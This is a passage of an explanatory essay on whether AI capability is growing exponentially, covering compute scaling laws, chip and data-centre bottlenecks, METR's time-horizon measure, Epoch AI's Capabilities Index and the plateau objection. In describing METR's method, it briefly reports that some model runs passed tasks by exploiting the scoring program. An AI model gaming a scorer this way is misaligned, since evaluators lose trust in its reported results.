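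If training compute grows fivefold each year, the reducible error falls by about a quarter annually, because 5^(−0.178) is about 0.75. The table starts from GPT-3's training compute and assumes the best split between model size and training data throughout.

| Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 × 10^23 | 0.177 | 1.99 |
| 1 | 1.5 × 10^24 | 0.133 | 1.95 |
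| 3 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 0.075 | 1.89 |
| 5 | 9.4 × 10^26 | 0.042 | 1.86 |

Compute rises about 3,000-fold, but total error falls by less than 7%. Error falls by 0.044 in the first year and by only 0.014 in the fifth, although the fifth year adds 625 times as much compute as the first.

This calculation depends heavily on the floor, which nobody knows precisely. Besiroglu and colleagues put its standard error at 0.03, not much smaller than the whole reducible error left in year five, so the formula gives only a rough idea of how much room for improvement remains. Leaving the floor out of the formula is worse. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that fits without it dramatically underestimate how fast the reducible error falls.

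Tiny reductions in error can accompany large gains in ability. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026), which reports how well the company's models since GPT-3.5 predict text before any later training, as measured by *pretraining loss*, or log-perplexity. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate for METR, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, that this loss fell by only about 0.022 a year on OpenAI's own code from 2022 to early 2026. The leap in coding ability that Amodei describes happened over roughly the same years.

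Better prediction accounts for only part of that improvement. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but does not capture the effect of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and co-wrote the early scaling-law research. Even for pretraining, a developer can't use a formula for average error to predict when a model will learn to do a particular job.

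### Algorithms as a second input

Researchers also find ways to reach the same performance with less compute. If these advances make training A times as efficient, C operations achieve what used to take A × C operations, and A × C is called the *effective compute*.

The growth of A, the second input to AI progress, is much less certain than that of the first. Most estimates fall between 2 and 6 times a year, the range given in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A forum post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, compares three estimates, including one by Amodei, of roughly 3 or 4 times a year. Estimates from direct comparisons of individual models vary far more. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), they range from 2 to 400 times a year with a median of about 10, and the paper calls the method "quite unreliable".

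If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year and doubles every 3.1 months. If compute growth then fell to 2.5-fold a year while algorithms improved as fast as before, effective compute would still grow 7.5-fold a year and double every 4.1 months.

Algorithms may not keep improving as they have, however. Researchers test new methods by training models with them, which takes a lot of compute. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Some advances also bring their full benefit only at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives the example of the balance between model size and data that the DeepMind team recommended. How much compute it saves depends on how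 much the developer has. Part of what looks like progress in algorithms may therefore come from growth in compute, and would slow if that growth slowed.

### What could slow compute down

Training runs will probably stop getting longer within a few years. Using 38 frontier language models released since 2020, Epoch AI estimates that run length has grown 1.4 times a year, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 1.5. But a run can be too long, because chips and algorithms improve while it is going on. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a given date and starts training T years earlier. A longer run does more work, but an earlier start means older chips and methods, which are less productive by a factor of e^(−gT), where g is their rate of improvement. The result is proportional to

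T × e^(−gT)

which is largest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve 3 times a year and chips 1.35 times, so g = ln(3 × 1.35) = 1.40. The best length is then 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. On current trends, frontier runs reach that length around May 2027, though the interval stretches from August 2025 to September 2029.

If training runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, compute growth would fall from 5 times a year to about 3.6 times (5/1.4). Developers could make up the difference by using more chips, if they can get them.

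Chip output is growing more slowly than frontier training compute. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, compared with roughly 6 times in 2023, when ChatGPT set off a rush for Nvidia's H100 chip. Signs of further slowing are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Other suppliers are still speeding up. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom doubled the computing power it shipped in TPUs, the chips it makes with Google, between the second and third quarters of 2026.

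All these figures are estimates because chip companies mostly do not disclose exact sales, as *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) explains. The bottleneck also changes over time. In 2025, factories could make enough of the processors themselves but ran short of advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

Training compute grows a hundredfold in 2.9 years (log 100 / log 5) if it multiplies by 5 each year, and in 5.0 years (log 100 / log 2.5) if it multiplies by 2.5. The last column of the table applies the corrected scaling law.

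| Yearly growth in training compute | Doubling time | Time for a hundredfold rise | Reducible error left after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times (trend since 2020) | 5.2 months | 2.9 years | 24% |
| 3.6 times (runs stop lengthening) | 6.5 months | 3.6 years | 32% |
| 2.5 times (growth in chip sales) | 9.1 months | 5.0 years | 44% |

Frontier training can grow faster than the chip supply for a while if the leading companies take a larger share of all chips, as they have been doing. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Allowing for better chips, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power rose about 17-fold over those two years, from the equivalent of roughly 100,000 H100s to 1.7 million. That total also covers experiments and serving about a billion users, so it only loosely indicates the size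 of training runs.

At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15–20% of the world's working AI compute, and the five American developers with the most compute used less than half. In an illustration from Epoch AI's newsletter, the top two start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, they can grow only as fast as chip production. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) describes many of the company estimates as substantially uncertain, but on any of them, the room to grow by taking a larger share would run out within several years unless growth slowed first.

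To keep up 4-fold growth, the world would then have to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres every year, even as chips improve. That spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up the economy. It does not predict that growth in compute will stop, because companies that kept their spending constant would still add chips each year.

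Lenders have so far been willing to finance the expansion of compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind an expansion that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Of that debt, investors lent $34.5 billion for Google-designed chips, and Broadcom promised to cover most of the possible losses on $30 billion of it. The investors charged 5.75% interest on the largest protected portion and 8.5% on the unprotected portion. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit.

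By contrast, The Information's account of a panel with executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda calls capital the primary bottleneck. All three companies rent out AI computing and need money to build more of it, so they are well placed to notice a shortage of capital but also have a reason to stress it. Epoch AI's evidence is stronger for the next year or two because it consists of actual loans, but it is less informative about later years. If the cost of a training run started at $1 billion in 2027 and grew by a factor of 3.5 each year, it would reach about $43 billion by 2030 and $1.8 trillion by 2033.

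A few companies already fund much of the growth in compute. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. In June 2026, their combined capital spending was on course to exceed their operating cash flow within months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Anthropic, which rents most of its compute, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If one or two of these companies lost confidence and cut spending, this smooth growth could slow quite suddenly.

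The time needed to build and power data centres also limits how fast training compute can grow. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so decisions made today largely determine how many will exist in 2028. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a growth rate of 3.3 times a year. The record for power capacity has grown more slowly, doubling every ten months, or 2.3 times a year, because chips have improved. As long as training runs keep lengthening by 1.4 times a year, the largest site could support growth in training compute of about 4.6 times a year. Once runs stop lengthening, developers who want training compute to grow faster than 3.3 times a year would have to spread a run over several sites. Export controls and local opposition to data centres could tighten these limits further.

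Training data must grow too, but more slowly than compute. Under the corrected scaling law, a hundredfold increase in compute calls for about nine times as much text. The optimal amount is about one trillion tokens for GPT-3's compute and about 36 trillion for a pretraining run as large as Grok 4's. The law applies only when every token is new. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) points out that developers often train on the same text several times, and that models learn less from repeated text than from new text. Developers can also add images, as well as text written by other models. A data shortage would thus mean that each unit of compute improves models less, though compute itself might keep growing on schedule.

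### What a slowdown would do to capability

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how much a compute slowdown would delay AI progress. They measure progress by METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a given probability, measured by how long the task takes human experts. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon at 50% reliability doubled about every seven months, and OpenAI's compute for research and training also grew exponentially.

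In their model the horizon depends on effective compute, A × C, and algorithms improve at a rate that depends on E, the compute that developers spend on experiments:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The A^(1−β) term allows for ideas becoming harder to find. After a while, A's growth rate settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If training and experiments take constant shares of total compute, then everything on the right-hand side grows in proportion to compute, and so does the horizon:

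growth rate of horizon = constant × growth rate of compute

The horizon's growth rate falls in proportion to compute's. In the slowdown from 5 to 2.5 times a year, compute's growth rate falls to 57% of what it was (log 2.5 / log 5), so the horizon's doubling time increases from seven months to about 12. Algorithmic progress no longer reduces the effect, because it slows too.

The model works only if the horizon follows a power law in effective compute. To test this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, whose members use nearly the same algorithms. A single slope explained about 91% of the remaining variation in horizon, and 95% after adjusting for how far each model's balance of size and data was from the most efficient one. They estimate that ten times the effective compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times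 as long. They acknowledge that the evidence is limited, since it comes from only two families and the gains seem to level off slightly at the top of the range.

They then used OpenAI's spending forecast to 2030, which *The Information* reported in September 2025. On that path, compute grows at nearly its historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI that can do month-long tasks with 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the remaining progress has to happen after the slowdown begins.

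Two variants test the assumptions. If the gains from compute level off, as the Llama and Qwen data weakly suggest, one-week tasks at 50% reliability arrive seven years late instead of two. If human researchers also contribute to algorithms, and their numbers keep growing, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by 45% instead of 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the time horizon, gives a less pessimistic forecast, in which limits on compute slow the horizon's growth "somewhat" and more investment in algorithms makes up part of the loss.

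Whitfill and colleagues' boldest assumption is that research labour, human or artificial, never becomes the main driver of better algorithms. They acknowledge that this rules out a *software-only singularity*, in which AI systems improve their successors ever faster without much more compute. The assumption began to look less safe soon after they published in November 2025. Cotra and Denain find that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast as before. The scaling law predicts that, with compute growing at its usual rate, each year's fall will be smaller than the last. These figures cover one company and one kind of text, and a burst of extra compute may explain part of the change. But if AI systems are now finding better algorithms much faster than people did, capability could grow faster even as compute growth slows.

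## How capability is measured and whether its growth is exponential

Compute matters to Amodei's argument only because of what it lets AI systems do. Researchers can check whether compute is growing exponentially by counting arithmetic operations, but capability has no agreed unit. They have invented several, and the shape of the growth depends partly on which one they choose.

### Why benchmark scores fill up

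A benchmark score is usually the percentage of tasks that a model gets right, so it can't pass 100% and can't keep growing exponentially. If a model scores 60%, no later model can double that score, however capable it is.

Steady progress also looks uneven because scores change less near the ends of the scale. Suppose the best model improves by the same amount every year, and its yearly scores on one test are 1.5%, 11%, 50%, 89% and 98.5%. Someone who followed only this test would see little progress, then two years of large gains, then an apparent stall. The models are still improving at the same rate, but the test has few tasks left that they fail. Researchers call such a benchmark *saturated*.

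Counting failures instead of successes helps measure progress for a while when scores are near 100%. A rise from 98% to 99% halves the failure rate, which in principle can keep halving indefinitely. On a test of 200 questions, though, that is a drop from four failures to two, which may be luck, and some of the last few failures may be mistakes in the answer key.

The usual remedy is to write a harder test, on which scores start low again. But the scores from the two tests don't form a single curve, because 30% on the hard test may take more ability than 90% on the easy one. METR's time horizon and Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) are both designed to put easy and hard tasks on one scale with no maximum.

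### Time horizon, step by step

Most of the tasks behind the time horizon, which METR expresses in human working time, come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them automatically. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses estimates.
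2. Each AI model attempts every task six times. Reviewers then look for runs in which the model passed by exploiting the scoring program, and rescore them.
3. For each model, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon.
4. METR plots the logarithm of the horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line to the leading models. The slope gives the doubling time.

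The curve in the third step is a logistic curve. If t is the length of a task and h is the model's horizon, the chance of success is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50% whatever β is. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR fits the curve to the logarithm of task length, so going from one minute to two counts as the same step as going from one hour to two.

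*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), an early version of the paper that introduced the measure, reports horizons about five times shorter at 80% reliability than at 50%. That implies a β of about 0.86. If the same curve held at higher reliability, a model with a 12-hour horizon at 50% reliability could do tasks of nearly two and a half hours with 80% reliability, but only three or four minutes with 99% reliability. METR does not publish 99% horizons. It would need many more very short tasks to measure them, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

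A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work alone. Models are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can do. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as one-hour tasks rather than one long task, because a thousand people could do them side by side.

METR found that an exponential with a seven-month doubling time fitted the time horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date. METR rejected an S-shaped curve because it had seen no sign of a slowdown.

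### Faster estimates from a test that was running out

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, expanded the organisation's task set from 170 to 228 tasks and remeasured 14 models. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, although METR had timed people on only five of them. The table compares the doubling times from the two task sets and converts the newer ones into yearly growth.

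| Period | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, version 1.1 | Yearly growth, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so the long-run comparison reuses their old estimates. For the period since 2023, the two versions cover mostly the same models, so the new tasks account for much of the change. With the new tasks, the original GPT-4's horizon fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214, which makes the trend steeper. METR concluded that the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The measured pace of AI progress therefore depends partly on which tasks the test includes.

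The estimated growth rate depends even more on the starting date. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the release, described the recent pace as about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. The same release can also yield figures of 3.6-fold or 17-fold, so a writer can select a calm or dramatic number.

METR published those rates before it found an error in its curve fitting, which it corrected on 3 March 2026. The error was in the regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes when data are thin. The journalist Derek Thompson had written that METR's February estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's newest model, was more than 14 hours. Two days after the correction, Cotra (2026) gave a figure of about 12 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

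Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally either. Its 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the set of tasks was nearly saturated. The top of that range is about 12 times the bottom, or 3.6 doublings. At the pace METR measured since 2023 or since 2024, that is 11 to 16 months of progress, so METR could hardly have used the test to distinguish Opus 4.6 from a model released a year later.

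On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon results and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Time horizons aren't capped at 100% as benchmark scores are, but the measure can still saturate because the tasks have a maximum length. When a model passes most of the longest tasks, its success rate would fall to 50% only on tasks longer than those, and the results can't show how much longer.

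The measurements of how long tasks take people are another source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis treating those times as uncertain. An error as large as the typical difference between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Including failed human attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raised the horizons by 28–47%. But the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation.

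If the times given for humans to complete tasks are all too long by the same factor, every time horizon is too long by that factor, and the slope of the trend line on a logarithmic scale stays the same. The slope can change only if the error varies with task length.

ErnestScribbler names one such error but could not test for it. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the times it recorded for those tasks were too short, and horizons have grown faster than its line shows. The effect would probably be modest. The range from one minute to 16 hours spans about ten doublings. If the 16-hour tasks would take a typical professional 32 hours, and the error built up evenly along the scale, the range would span about eleven doublings, and the true doubling time would be only about 9% shorter.

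### METR's November 2026 update

METR needed harder tasks, and it released new results on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the abilities that matter for speeding up AI research were also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, says METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgement than at coding.

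In one of the open-ended tasks, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers graded the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Those two statements are somewhat hard to reconcile, but by either one, the models are well short of a good human researcher.

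Grades like these can show improvement but not exponential growth. "Borderline above" is better than "clearly below", but nobody can say whether it is two or ten times as good. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

Growth in METR's time horizon may not reflect general progress. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and METR can also score those tasks most easily. A measure based on them will therefore tend to cover the work on which developers can train their models most effectively. The exponential trend may not extend to work such as choosing a research direction or judging whether an experiment was worth doing.

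### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* takes a different route and combines the scores from many existing benchmarks into one scale. The statistical model behind it comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It gives every AI model a single number, its capability C, and every benchmark two numbers, a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's predicted score on the benchmark is

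1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise on either side of that point. A computer then searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores at once. The made-up scores of 1.5%, 11%, 50%, 89% and 98.5% follow this curve, with a slope of 0.15 and a model that gains 14 capability points a year.

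The method can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose an old model and a middle one were both tested on an easy benchmark, and the middle one and a new one were both tested on a hard benchmark. The middle model's two scores show how much harder the second benchmark is, which places the old and new models on the same scale. As the best models approach the maximum score on old benchmarks, newer benchmarks can still distinguish between them. The index can therefore be extended for as long as people keep writing harder benchmarks.

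The scores alone do not determine where the scale starts or how large a point is. Adding 1,000 to every capability and difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, as would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the distance between those two models.

Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Since September 2024, 13 models have set a record, from o1-mini at 136.6 to Claude Fable 5 at 162.5 in June 2026. When Epoch AI took its data on 1 September, the trend line had reached about 165 and no model had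 yet beaten Fable 5, but Fable 5's score was still within the 90% prediction interval.

The index distinguishes between recent models much more finely than the time horizon did. Its 90% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is 3.3 points wide, which is less than three months of progress at the current rate. This precision depends on the assumption that one number can sum up a model. Narrow intervals around two models' averages do not show how much their strengths differ.

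### One set of models, several curves

Epoch AI describes the growth in its index as linear, while METR describes the growth in its time horizons as exponential, even though they measure many of the same models. The table lists six models that both organisations have measured, with METR's version 1.1 figures from before the March correction.

| Model | Release | Time horizon at 50% (METR) | Doublings since GPT-4 | ECI (Epoch AI) |
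|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 0 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 4.1 | 141.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 101 minutes | 4.9 | 143.0 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 5.1 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 5.9 | 150.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 6.5 | 150.0 |

From GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, the horizon became 91 times as long, while the index rose by 19%. The two measures agree fairly well when the horizon's growth is counted in doublings. Each doubling corresponds to about 3.7 index points, so a rise of 14 points a year corresponds to 3.8 doublings a year, or one every 96 days. This is between METR's estimates of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

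The index behaves like a logarithm. In its formula, the odds of success on a task are e^(α(C − D)), so a gain of a fixed number of points multiplies the odds by the same factor wherever it occurs. With a slope α of 0.15, a gain of 14 points multiplies them by about eight. Epoch AI's chart would curve upwards like METR's if it showed these odds instead of points, and METR's growth would be linear if it were reported in doublings instead of minutes. OpenAI's pretraining loss differs from both, having fallen only slowly over much of the same period.

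Earthquake magnitudes work similarly. A one-point rise in magnitude means the ground moves ten times as far, so a seismologist can describe a series of ever larger earthquakes as a linear rise in magnitude or an exponential rise in movement. But the seismologist can also measure the movement itself in millimetres. Capability has no known equivalent of that measurement, so nobody can settle whether it is "really" growing linearly or exponentially.

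The time horizon is measured in hours, which have a true zero and which employers pay for. A model that can do eight-hour tasks is also useful for things that a model limited to four-hour tasks cannot do. These are good reasons to prefer hours to index points for some purposes, but they do not show that each doubling of the time horizon is an equal step in ability. A model that can keep a project on course for a week may need little more ability to do so for two, so the later doublings could be much easier than the earlier ones.

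In July 2026 METR itself proposed a measure in dollars, the *expenditure horizon*, which is the budget at which people become better value than AI at improving something. METR pointed out that the time horizon counts only passes and failures, which loses information when a task has a range of possible scores. The time horizon also does not fully specify how much a model may spend on computing, which matters once a model can keep improving its answer by spending as much as a person would cost.

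METR tried the new measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People needed very roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1% improvement. After spending more than $10,000, AI agents had expenditure horizons between zero and $3,000. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR checked them again. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real but modest improvements.

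The dollar measure works only while returns to spending diminish faster for AI than for people. Once that stops being true, AI stays ahead at every budget and the expenditure horizon is undefined. On a chart, the horizon would rise towards infinity and then disappear, even though the AI had become only somewhat better.

### Whether any axis measures capability in general

A single number can measure general capability only if a model that is better at one kind of work is better at other kinds by a predictable amount. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 have index scores within 0.05 points of each other, yet METR's best estimate of Opus 4.5's time horizon is 1.5 times its estimate for GPT-5. The confidence intervals overlap, so the difference may be noise. But METR also found that time horizons in other fields follow similar exponential trends at quite different levels, and it expects horizons to vary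 by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

Even within software, a task's length does not fully capture its difficulty. METR looked at how GPT-5 did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to its estimated horizon at the time. The model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This suggests that something other than length usually determined whether GPT-5 succeeded on these tasks.

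METR's tasks are also cleaner than most paid work. Each comes with clear instructions and needs no knowledge of earlier conversations or of a company's code. The people METR timed also lacked that background, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or a freelance contractor could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project would often be quicker. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and that they did substantially worse when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic check.

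Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR should have made the messier tasks its main result. In METR's original paper, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. The models in that paper are now long out of date, so the 30% figure is weak evidence of current ability. The criticism of METR's emphasis still has merit, because a chart of the messier tasks would have spread much less widely.

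According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models did worse on real work tasks its employees gave them than on METR's original tasks. Naam (2026) estimates the size of this gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. METR has not measured every recent model, so some forecasters predict a model's time horizon from its ECI score. At 80% reliability, Naam finds that these predictions are 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google.

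Those ratios are a strong reason not to treat a 16-hour horizon as the ability to do two days of anyone's job. They are consistent with METR's earlier warning of differences at least that large. A constant ratio would not change the growth rate. If horizons on real work were always 1/33 of those on METR's tasks, they would double just as often and reach any given length about five doublings later, or 15 to 22 months at recent rates.

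A widening gap would be more serious, and Naam says the gap is widening. From June to October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than METR's trend would predict. This record covers only four months at one company, and employees may hand over harder work as models improve, which would keep the measured success rate down. But if the gap keeps growing, the exponential in METR's chart describes progress on well-specified software tasks much better than progress on workplace tasks.

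### What does not depend on the unit

Changing the unit can change the shape of a curve but not the order of the models on it. A model with a longer horizon than another also has more doublings, and it would still rank higher if METR reported the square root of the minutes. METR's tasks and Epoch AI's benchmarks are different tests, so the order could differ between them, but in the table it is the same except for the near-tie between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. On both measures, the best models of 2026 are far ahead of those of 2023.

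The steadiness of each trend is also informative. Anyone can make past data form a straight line by choosing a convenient scale afterwards, but it is much harder to choose a scale on which future models will also fit the line. METR published its method in March 2025, applied it to new models for the rest of the year, and found growth consistent with the historical trend. This was a fair test because METR had chosen its unit before those models were tested.

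How smooth the growth looks depends on the period measured. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-4 set a record in March 2023 that stood until February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus beat it by only 0.3 points. A politician who checked on AI at the end of 2023 could reasonably have concluded that the frontier had not advanced since the spring. Over two or three years, both measures rise consistently enough to support forecasts of how the next models will perform on similar tests.

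Neither the trend in task length nor the trend in index points shows how fast danger is growing, because danger could rise with either measure and the test results would be the same.

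## The objection that progress will plateau

Amodei's argument depends on AI capability continuing to grow, but even a perfect record of exponential growth would not show that it will. The most common objection is the slogan "all exponentials eventually become sigmoids". A *sigmoid*, or S-curve, starts out like an exponential, then flattens at a ceiling. In an epidemic, for example, the total number of cases multiplies while almost everyone can still catch the disease, then levels off as the virus runs out of people to infect.

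Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a blog post from May 2026, criticizes the slogan but accepts that it is true. Its example from technology is the airspeed record. Jets replaced propellers, engineers improved each kind of engine until it reached its limit, and the record stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough economic or political reason to build anything faster. The dispute is therefore about when AI progress will level off and how capable AI will be by then.

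A little algebra makes the objection stronger. The usual S-curve is the logistic curve

h(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

where K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate and t₀ is the *inflection point*, after which each month adds less than the month before. At the inflection point the curve has reached exactly half its ceiling. Long before then it almost coincides with the exponential K × e^(r(t − t₀)), and the fraction by which it falls short of that exponential equals h/K, the share of the ceiling already reached. At 1% of the ceiling the shortfall is 1%, and at 10% it is 10%. Even at the inflection point it is only half, or one doubling. METR's 95% interval for GPT-5's time horizon runs from 117 to 480 minutes, so a single measurement could barely reveal a gap of that size. Someone watching METR's chart could pass the inflection point without noticing.

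Some enthusiasts treat the difference between exponential and logistic growth as a technicality. The blog post *Large language models are not improving exponentially* criticises Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, for announcing exponential improvements everywhere while conceding in an aside that "technically" he meant logistic ones. The post is right that this is a large concession, because logistic growth eventually levels off.

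### A sigmoid through METR's data

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that AI progress had already passed its inflection point. They fitted a logistic curve to METR's original estimates for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1 Codex Max (November 2025), and found an inflection point on 6 June 2025. According to Ge, Bastani and Bastani, METR had also considered a sigmoid but put the inflection point far in the future.

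The three researchers, all at the University of Pennsylvania, say that continued exponential growth is also plausible and that they aim to show how fragile the forecasts are. Their paper for the machine-learning conference ICML is bolder. Its title begins with *Position* and changes the original question into a statement that AI capabilities are not increasing exponentially.

Their sigmoid fits METR's numbers more closely than METR's exponential does. Its mean squared error is 27, against 340 for the exponential, or a typical miss of about 5 minutes instead of 18. But they calculated these errors on the same 15 models they had used to fit the curve. A sigmoid also has three adjustable parameters and an exponential has two, and an extra parameter nearly always improves the fit to the data used to set it.

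Measuring errors in minutes also gives the latest models nearly all the weight. A curve that puts GPT-4's horizon at half of METR's original 5.4 minutes adds 7 to the sum of squared errors, while one that misses GPT-5.1 Codex Max's 173 minutes by 10% adds 299. A sigmoid can therefore fit the 2023 data badly and still score well if it passes close to the 2025 models. METR fits its line to the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts the same at any length.

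Another result from Ge and colleagues suggests that the scores depend heavily on how they fitted each curve. They also tried a more flexible exponential model that includes METR's simple exponential as a special case. Its error was 2,875, which is worse than the simple exponential's. That could not have happened if they had fitted the flexible model to minimise the same error. They acknowledge that the comparison "is not fair" for this reason.

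The paper's curve also implies a ceiling, which can be checked against later models. The paper doesn't give the ceiling, but a logistic curve levels off at twice its value at the inflection point, which here is June 2025. METR's nearest measurements on the same tasks were 94 minutes for o3 in April and 109 minutes for Grok 4 in July, so the curve was at roughly 100 minutes in June and its ceiling is roughly 200 minutes.

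Later readings were much higher, including the 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

| Model | METR published | Time horizon at 50% | 95% interval | Multiple of the implied ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (original tasks) | December 2025 | 4.8 hours | 1.8–21 hours | 1.4 |
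| Claude Opus 4.6 (version 1.1) | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours | 3.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (version 1.1) | May 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours | at least 4.8 |

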